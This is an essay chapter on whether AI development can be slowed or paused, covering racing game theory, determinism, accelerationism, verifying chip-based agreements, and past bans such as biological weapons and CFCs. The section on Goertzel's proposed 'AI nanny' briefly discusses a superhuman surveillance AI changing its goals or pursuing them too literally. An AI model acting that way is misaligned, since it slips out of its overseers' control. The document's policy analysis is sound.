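Faster laws help only if laws can slow a technology at all, and many people doubt that they can. Some argue that a country or company that holds back will lose to competitors that don't. Others, called technological determinists, think inventions arrive once the knowledge behind them exists, whatever anyone decides. Competitors could in principle agree to hold back together, but determinists expect such an agreement to fail too.

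### Why rivals race

Vinge thought that work towards the singularity would continue even if every government was "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that all advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this as a game between two countries that can each pause AI development or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Controlling powerful AI is worth another 4, which they split equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

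| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A advances | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Country A does better by advancing than by pausing, whether B advances or pauses, and the same is true for B. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

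The dilemma depends on these invented numbers. If advancing alone carried a 35% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, it would be worth slightly less than 2.5, and each country would rather pause if it expected the other to pause too. Each would still race if it expected the other to race, but they would mainly need reassurance that the other would pause. How frightened governments are therefore matters a great deal, although Vinge thought it wouldn't.

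A leader also has some room to hold back alone. Suppose a follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount a each month, and copying the leader closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops with a gap of G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Copying helps less as the gap shrinks, so a follower closes the last part of it slowly. In Gan's main scenario, which also lets research speed up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months. A country with a six-month lead in Gan's scenario could therefore pause for most of a year and still be ahead, but a longer pause would end as Vinge predicted.

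### How a race erodes safety

Racers may also neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

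Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own AI riskier, which costs it ε times the 1/n chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

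| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, as one would expect. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how they or their rivals are doing. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. This complicates the case for more openness about AI progress. Inspections can reassure two countries that have agreed to stop, but if the countries are still racing, inspections let each see how close the other is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

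The percentages rest on the assumptions that safety always slows development, that one winner takes everything and that nobody can make a deal, so they are not forecasts. Even so, the model gives little support to fatalism. Teams can merge, governments can build trust, and funders can favour kinds of AI where neglecting safety gains little.

### Are inventions inevitable?

Determinists also cite inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them. The Technium quotes one, the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in four countries in 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were normal. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools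 exist and enough scientists are working on the problem. He added that people had been independently rediscovering this idea for centuries.

A list of striking cases of independent discovery doesn't show how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure this. In structural biology, which has unusually complete records, about 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents, the figure was at most 0.02%. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an idea you abandon, the idea will probably stay unpublished for 20 years.

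But important ideas attract more people. Clancy calculates that if each abandoned idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, only 12% would remain undiscovered after 20 years. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person had worked on or plausibly described 105 of them, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

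Everyone can already see that powerful AI matters, so if one laboratory gave up on it, others would carry on. That is good evidence that no single inventor can prevent a technology, but inventors who work independently can still depend on the same law or supplier. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied to patent a device much like the transistor, but nobody could make materials good enough to build it. Bell Labs filed for its own transistor 22 years later. A government that controls a necessary input, such as advanced chips, can delay many inventors at once.

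Large, capable groups of researchers have also missed each other's discoveries for long periods. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy cites the American Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on one problem for 20 years until a Soviet colleague helped. This fits the conclusion of *Are Technologies Inevitable* that major kinds of technology probably emerge eventually, but policy can do a lot to change their timing, order and details.

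### Autonomous technology

The French thinker Jacques Ellul made a broader case in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any method people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in a factory or a government office. He argued that once people judge every method by its efficiency, they have no real choice left, and technique develops by its own logic.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) but drew a less fatalistic conclusion. Winner thought people drift into new technologies without asking what else will change, then adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. On this view, technology is out of control largely because people don't try to control it.

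The boldest recent statement of this argument is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. The paper compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. The founders expect roughly the same technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. As one piece of evidence, they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and estimate that the computing power it needed first became available around 2020.

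They address the obvious counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, and many countries built those. They accept that the world has so far held back from human cloning, but point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that nobody can forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, though "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

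That concession covers most of what is in dispute, because delaying a technology controls when it arrives and regulating it controls how people use it. The remaining claim is that people cannot prevent technologies from arriving or change the order in which they arrive, and simultaneous invention is poor evidence about order.

Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the narrower claim is also very hard to test, because one can always say that a technology nobody built wasn't decisive enough. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. His better example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported long before it could compete. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity's ability to act together can improve, which would make past failures a less reliable guide.

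Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this undermines the claim of inevitability, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen regardless. Something can be inevitable and still happen sooner with help, but a company that believes it can speed up AI should also believe that others can slow it down.

### The case for going faster

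Barnett and colleagues think people should hasten full automation because it would bring enormous wealth and cures that greatly extend people's lives. This makes them accelerationists, who hold that slowing technology is harmful as well as futile. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the same position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also called for deliberate effort to ensure that the law of accelerating returns continues to hold, but a trend that needs such effort is closer to a goal than a law.

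Delay does have a downside. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay in its arrival would lead to about six million more deaths.

Accelerationists can consistently believe that a slowdown would only postpone AI and that postponing it would be terrible. But they then agree with their opponents that governments can affect the timing, and the argument is about whether a delay would do more good than harm. Even if a one-year delay led to six million deaths, it would save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, because six million is less than 0.1 percent of the people alive. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible should still reject the delay, but for that reason and not because steering is impossible.

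### Choosing a direction

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people choose the direction of technology, and that the choice reflects the interests of whoever has power. In the early Industrial Revolution, British factory owners used machines to replace skilled workers and impose longer hours, and real wages hardly rose for decades. Workers gained much more later in the nineteenth century, when they had unions and votes, and when new industries needed more workers.

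Acemoglu and Johnson think AI companies now put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make workers more useful. Taxes are part of the reason. By Acemoglu's estimates, the United States taxes labour at over 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%, so a company can save money by automating a job even when a person does it just as well. The two economists would reduce this difference and subsidise technology that helps workers.

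Barnett and colleagues reply that tools for workers will eventually lose to machines that replace workers. A better vacuum cleaner still needs somebody to push it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no one present. The strength of this argument depends on how much cheaper the robots are. A change in taxes could reverse an employer's decision if a robot is 10% cheaper than a cleaner, but no plausible tax would do so if the robot costs a hundredth as much.

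The book makes a good case that governments can influence which uses of a technology develop first and who benefits. It gives much less reason to think that one country could prevent powerful AI from being developed, because most of its examples are about what people did with machines they already had.

### What inspectors could check

If competition is the problem, the natural remedy is an agreement each side can verify. Both countries in Gan's game prefer pausing together to racing, but neither can trust the other's promise to pause.

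Most proposals borrow from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declarations are correct (the declared material is there) and complete (nothing has been left out). Completeness is harder to check. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that the results of model evaluations are genuine. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they count in data centres. A large undeclared data centre would also be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity.

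It is harder to find out what the chips are doing without exposing company secrets or customers' data. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Monitors could therefore learn a lot about how chips are being used from the traffic between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the equipment.

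The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed an agreement of this kind called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, training would take place only in audited data centres, and research would be open to view.

Verification gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model becomes cheaper and spreads to more owners. On the figures given earlier, efficiency triples each year and chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. Together these cut the cost of training a model of a given capability by a factor of 4.5 each year, or about 90 over three years. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $11 million, which thousands of companies could afford. An agreement that also stopped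 research on efficiency would slow the fall in cost, but inspectors can't check for new ideas by counting them, as they can with chips.

### How long an agreement could hold

Gan's main result is that an agreement can become unstable even if nobody breaks it. Suppose both countries pause and the follower later starts a secret programme. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If not, the follower gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because the follower's average payoff from cheating then falls to the 2.5 it would get by complying.

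That sounds easy, but inspectors have to find the programme before the follower overtakes. If they make m discoveries per month on average and have w months, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

m × w ≥ 0.383

The less time inspectors have, the more monitoring the countries need. Gan sets the cost of a monitoring level m at 27m for each country. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that, which limits m to about 0.056. At that limit, the agreement works only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months.

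That time shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If each country also verifies that the other is doing the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. A leader that takes two months to restart after discovering a violation can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

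Those dates depend on invented payoffs. The useful finding is that growing compute drives the whole effect, so in this model an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop it. The drawback is that a freeze would also limit supply for ordinary customers, who use the same chips.

An agreement between near-equals is also harder to sustain. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the agreement to start unless monitoring were cheaper. This favors negotiating while one side is clearly ahead, although that side may then see little reason to negotiate.

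The model leaves out an important drawback of inspection. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's secrets. A country would find it difficult to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre that trains models for its military.

Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a threat to resume it if the other side cheats isn't believable. Gan finds that when a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused even if the follower cheats, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable again after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

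### Washington and Beijing

Neither government welcomed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Donald Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins". In terms of Gan's game, Trump puts a very high value on control, which makes advancing alone more tempting.

Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Beijing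 hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and that China's state security chief wants faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. Beijing objects to an arrangement designed to keep it behind, rather than to rules in general.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls can support a pause, because a slower follower gives the leader more time to respond. Gan estimates that cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by 10% adds about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time. Better protection against theft can therefore help as much as tighter chip controls. But export controls make it harder to persuade China to sign any agreement, and give it a stronger reason to build its own chip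 industry, whose sales records American inspectors could not easily check.

Smaller steps need less trust. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hotline for AI incidents would also need little trust, because it requires no inspections. If an AI agent in one country broke into the other's power grid by accident, officials could explain before anyone retaliated. But a hotline does not slow a race, and Washington and Moscow went on building missiles after they set up theirs in 1963.

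Even a firm agreement between the two governments would have to deal with models whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. If the same lag applied to METR's time horizons, Kimi could complete tasks a little over half as long as those the closed models could. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An agreement could restrict only future releases, and China has promoted open models as a matter of policy. The lag might grow during a pause if the companies behind open models depend heavily on copying the leaders.

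Britain wants to start with broader principles. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The proposed subjects mostly concern how companies build and use AI, and none is a limit on chips or training runs. That makes the compact easier to sign, but it would leave each country free to advance as fast as it can. Independent checks could still be valuable later, because governments that wanted a verified pause would need experienced inspectors.

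## Giving a technology up, and how past bans have held

A verified halt to AI would be a form of relinquishment, the remedy Bill Joy proposed for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in a Wired essay after ruling out the alternatives. The worst weapons of the twentieth century required scarce materials and government laboratories, which limited who could build them, but Joy expected the new technologies to require mostly knowledge. Companies were developing them for profit, and once a dangerous design existed, anyone could copy it.

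Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could settle other planets, but most of humanity would be left behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. They could also build shields, which he thought would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threat. One proposed shield against runaway nanobots would work like an immune system for the biosphere, and it could attack what it was meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that people would have to limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

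The step about shields is the weakest in Joy's argument, because his examples were huge systems meant to stop every attack, and a better vaccine would not have their side effects. He was more realistic about enforcement. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test by its radioactivity, but a laboratory working on a cure can look just like one working on a weapon. Joy therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for the company secrets inspectors would see, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

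### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil's main objections are to banning whole fields. He argued that benefits and dangers come from the same research, and that a ban would drive it underground. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it was the result of miniaturisation in a great many separate projects. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) went further and said that stopping all three technologies was not feasible without "a totalitarian system".

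He did accept fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up selected parts of a technology. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Under the guideline, described in the institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical entities that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

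Banning only nanobots that can copy themselves in nature would give up very little. A nanobot that needs a factory tank and chemicals not found in nature to copy itself could do most of the same jobs as one that can use leaves and soil, but it couldn't multiply if it escaped. Inspectors could also test for the banned ability, at least in principle.

But the guideline is voluntary, and a terrorist would want the kind of nanobot it forbids. Nanobots are also an unusually easy case, because their dangerous property is separate from the useful ones. With AI, customers pay for the ability to plan a long research project, and that same ability makes a model dangerous. Goertzel (2011) points out in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that Kurzweil himself called the right granularity "the most challenging issue to resolve".

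### What enforcement might take

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a weapon of mass destruction were easy to make. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he has to explain why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes every physics department, the dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some will work out the reason. After explosions destroy the first few cities, the police can confiscate glass and batteries, but they will never find them all.

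Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks it was luck that they weren't easier to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put one back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

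Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general is hopeless, and that succeeding would be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. Like Kurzweil, he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. One of his examples is enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but nuclear weapons much easier to build. The company Global Laser Enrichment is nevertheless preparing to build a commercial enrichment plant in the United States.

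Once somebody has drawn a black ball that individuals can use, Bostrom thinks the only general solution is to catch every attacker in advance. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city whatever the punishment. If each of them tries once, the police have to stop 99.99% of them to keep the expected number of destroyed cities below one.

Changing people's minds would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the range of possible numbers spans three to six powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers lowers the risk by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

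Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", worn by everyone around the neck, to show what the policing might look like. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous feed to AI systems, which alert a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send the police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

Critics see Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance as a plan for tyranny. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom, replies that Bostrom calls it necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists. That is correct, and Bostrom openly leaves the case against surveillance to others. But he also writes that in some scenarios surveillance would have to be in place before the technology is invented. A government would then have to accept a definite loss of freedom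 for protection that might never be needed. Surveillance could also make a dictatorship permanent, or radicalise some of the people being watched and so create more attackers. It would do nothing about dangers that come from governments themselves, for which Bostrom thinks the world needs effective global governance.

Training a frontier model still takes a data centre that inspectors can find, so AI is not yet an easily made weapon in Bostrom's sense. But training costs are falling, so inspectors who begin enforcing a ban by watching a few data centres might later have to watch thousands of companies, and eventually individuals.

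### The AI nanny

Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted that government agencies could enforce even fine-grained relinquishment. He thought they were too slow, and that each year people could do more damage with less money and skill. He proposed giving the job to an "AI nanny", a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would connect to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots.

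*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an AI whose programmed goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything whose result a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. People would use the time to work out what sort of singularity they wanted. Goertzel also considered a nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

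The proposal depends on a nanny being much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it improves itself without limit. But according to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel had addressed a different worry in 2011, that the nanny might change its goals to suit itself. He argued that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to turn selfish, because the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology.

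But a machine can also do great harm by pursuing its original goals too literally. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the goals perfectly. He suggested adding another goal, that the machine stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood the others, but conceded that it might misunderstand that one too.

His plan looks harder now than it did in 2011. He expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers had written in, and thought it might be much harder to turn an AI into a nanny if its designers had a weak understanding of how it worked. Developers of today's frontier models have only a weak understanding of how they work. He also accepted that installing a nanny would require either unprecedented cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. Governments that could cooperate that closely could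 probably enforce a ban without a superhuman machine, and a party that acted alone would be taking over the world.

### Six cases of restraint

Past bans required neither a panopticon nor a nanny, although most of them covered things that few people badly wanted.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Biologists put off the most dangerous experiments for longer.

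The 1970s pause on some recombinant DNA experiments held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody had to stop for long. When work resumed, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory for some experiments, a precaution similar to the one Kurzweil used as an example 25 years later. By the early 1980s American regulators had relaxed most of the rules because the accidents people feared had not happened.

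Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy called this a "shining example of relinquishment" and explained that it was in America's interest because the weapons took enormous effort to develop, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling.

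The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention had no inspectors to catch the violation, and it still has none. Most countries have probably complied anyway, because biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own population, but a ban like this does not work well against a country that wants the weapons.

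**Ozone-destroying chemicals.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making nearly all CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

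Companies had substitutes for CFCs ready or nearly ready, a handful of manufacturers made most of the world's supply, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of the banned gases again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. CFCs are easy to police because illegal production shows up in air samples. They were also easy to give up, because people didn't care which gas cooled their refrigerators.

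**Nuclear weapons.** In 1946, Oppenheimer and others proposed that countries hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The American version, the Baruch Plan, was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites other researchers who draw a lesson for AI, that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

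The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had a more limited goal. Countries without the bomb agreed not to acquire one, while five countries kept theirs and promised to work towards disarmament. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first weapons after the treaty took effect, but South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The restraint has mostly held because bomb material is scarce, inspectors can look for it, and many countries rely on an ally's weapons. The treaty did not stop countries that already had the bomb from expanding their arsenals, which peaked at a combined 70,000 warheads.

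At least 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third baby from his experiment was born in 2019. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since.

The restraint holds without a treaty because the work needs doctors who could lose their licences, and because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening embryos. It may be weakening, as American start-ups have been raising money for embryo-editing research since 2025. The case also shows that enforcement usually comes after the act. The court punished He Jiankui after the babies were born, which would have been too late if he had made something that could spread.

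**Mirror life.** Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built entirely from the opposite forms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

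Holding off on building mirror bacteria is almost exactly Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, because a mirror bacterium could copy itself in nature, while researchers can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. But the restraint has lasted only two years, and nobody has had to resist much temptation, since building a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away when the scientists published their warning.

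### Counting technologies that nobody built

Surveys of many cases suggest that restraint is more common than people assume. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes dozens of examples of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out.

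Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. She also points out that people can coordinate without a treaty, because stigma or a shared view of the danger is sometimes enough.

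Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, then looked for technologies that people had not pursued despite strong incentives. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons from the first three case studies: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Social norms did much to hold back all three, especially when regulations backed them up. Regulators also had good reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful.

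Scientists were especially influential early on. For decades, climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo, until the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than 20-fold. Evidently, a small scientific community can hold a technology back for a long time, though a single respected member can end that restraint.

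How much this evidence proves depends on how the researchers chose their cases. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which need much more analysis. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been. If there were 500, 160 cases of restraint would be about a third of them, but if there were 10,000, they would be under 2%. People who look for examples of restraint also tend to find them, and the same is true of people who look for simultaneous inventions.

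Another problem is that people may have had little motive to keep some of these technologies. Maas includes electric cars, which he says lost out in America in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries were poor. Similarly, a country that drops a weapon because it doesn't work has not shown restraint. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about his own cases is similar. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but it is unclear who could have collected the money.

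There is also a bias in the other direction, because people are less likely to remember a weapon that was quietly cancelled than one that was built, like the atomic bomb. Maas thinks historians also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. So we can't use the surveys to estimate how often restraint succeeds, but they do show that it sometimes does, and they give some idea of the conditions that help.

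Maas writes that countries and companies have found it easier to stop a project when it had a long way to go, an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, or when a single institution controlled it. By that standard, AI would be hard to give up, because AI companies sell every intermediate step and several are racing one another.

Korzekwa adds that the harm from earlier technologies mostly grew with how much of them people built. Two nuclear power stations, for example, are about twice as risky as one. If a single powerful AI could endanger everyone, regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would not be enough. Nor would a non-proliferation effort as successful as the one that has limited nuclear weapons to nine countries.

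### Restraint when the trend is fast

| Case | How long it has lasted | Was there a fast exponential trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Seven months, then safety rules | Not yet |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation | No |
| CFCs | Since 1989, with one large known breach | Production doubled every five or six years in the 1960s |
| New nuclear powers | Since 1970, with three lasting additions | In the power of bombs, but not in the number of owners |
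| Edited babies | One scientist known to have broken it | In the tools |
| Mirror life | Since December 2024 | In the tools |

CFCs are the clearest case of governments reversing exponential growth. But the growth was in factory output, so it ended when the factories closed. It was also slow, with a doubling time more than 15 times as long as the 3.6 months that METR reports for AI time horizons.

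The power of nuclear bombs grew much faster. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, equivalent to a doubling about every ten months. Two explosions are too few to establish a trend, and much of the increase came from a single change, from fission to fusion. Still, the growth stopped soon afterwards. The largest bomb ever tested, in 1961, was only about three times as powerful as Castle Bravo. Growth probably stopped mainly because missiles had become more accurate, so a bigger explosion added little. AI has not reached that point, since a more capable model is still worth more to almost every buyer.

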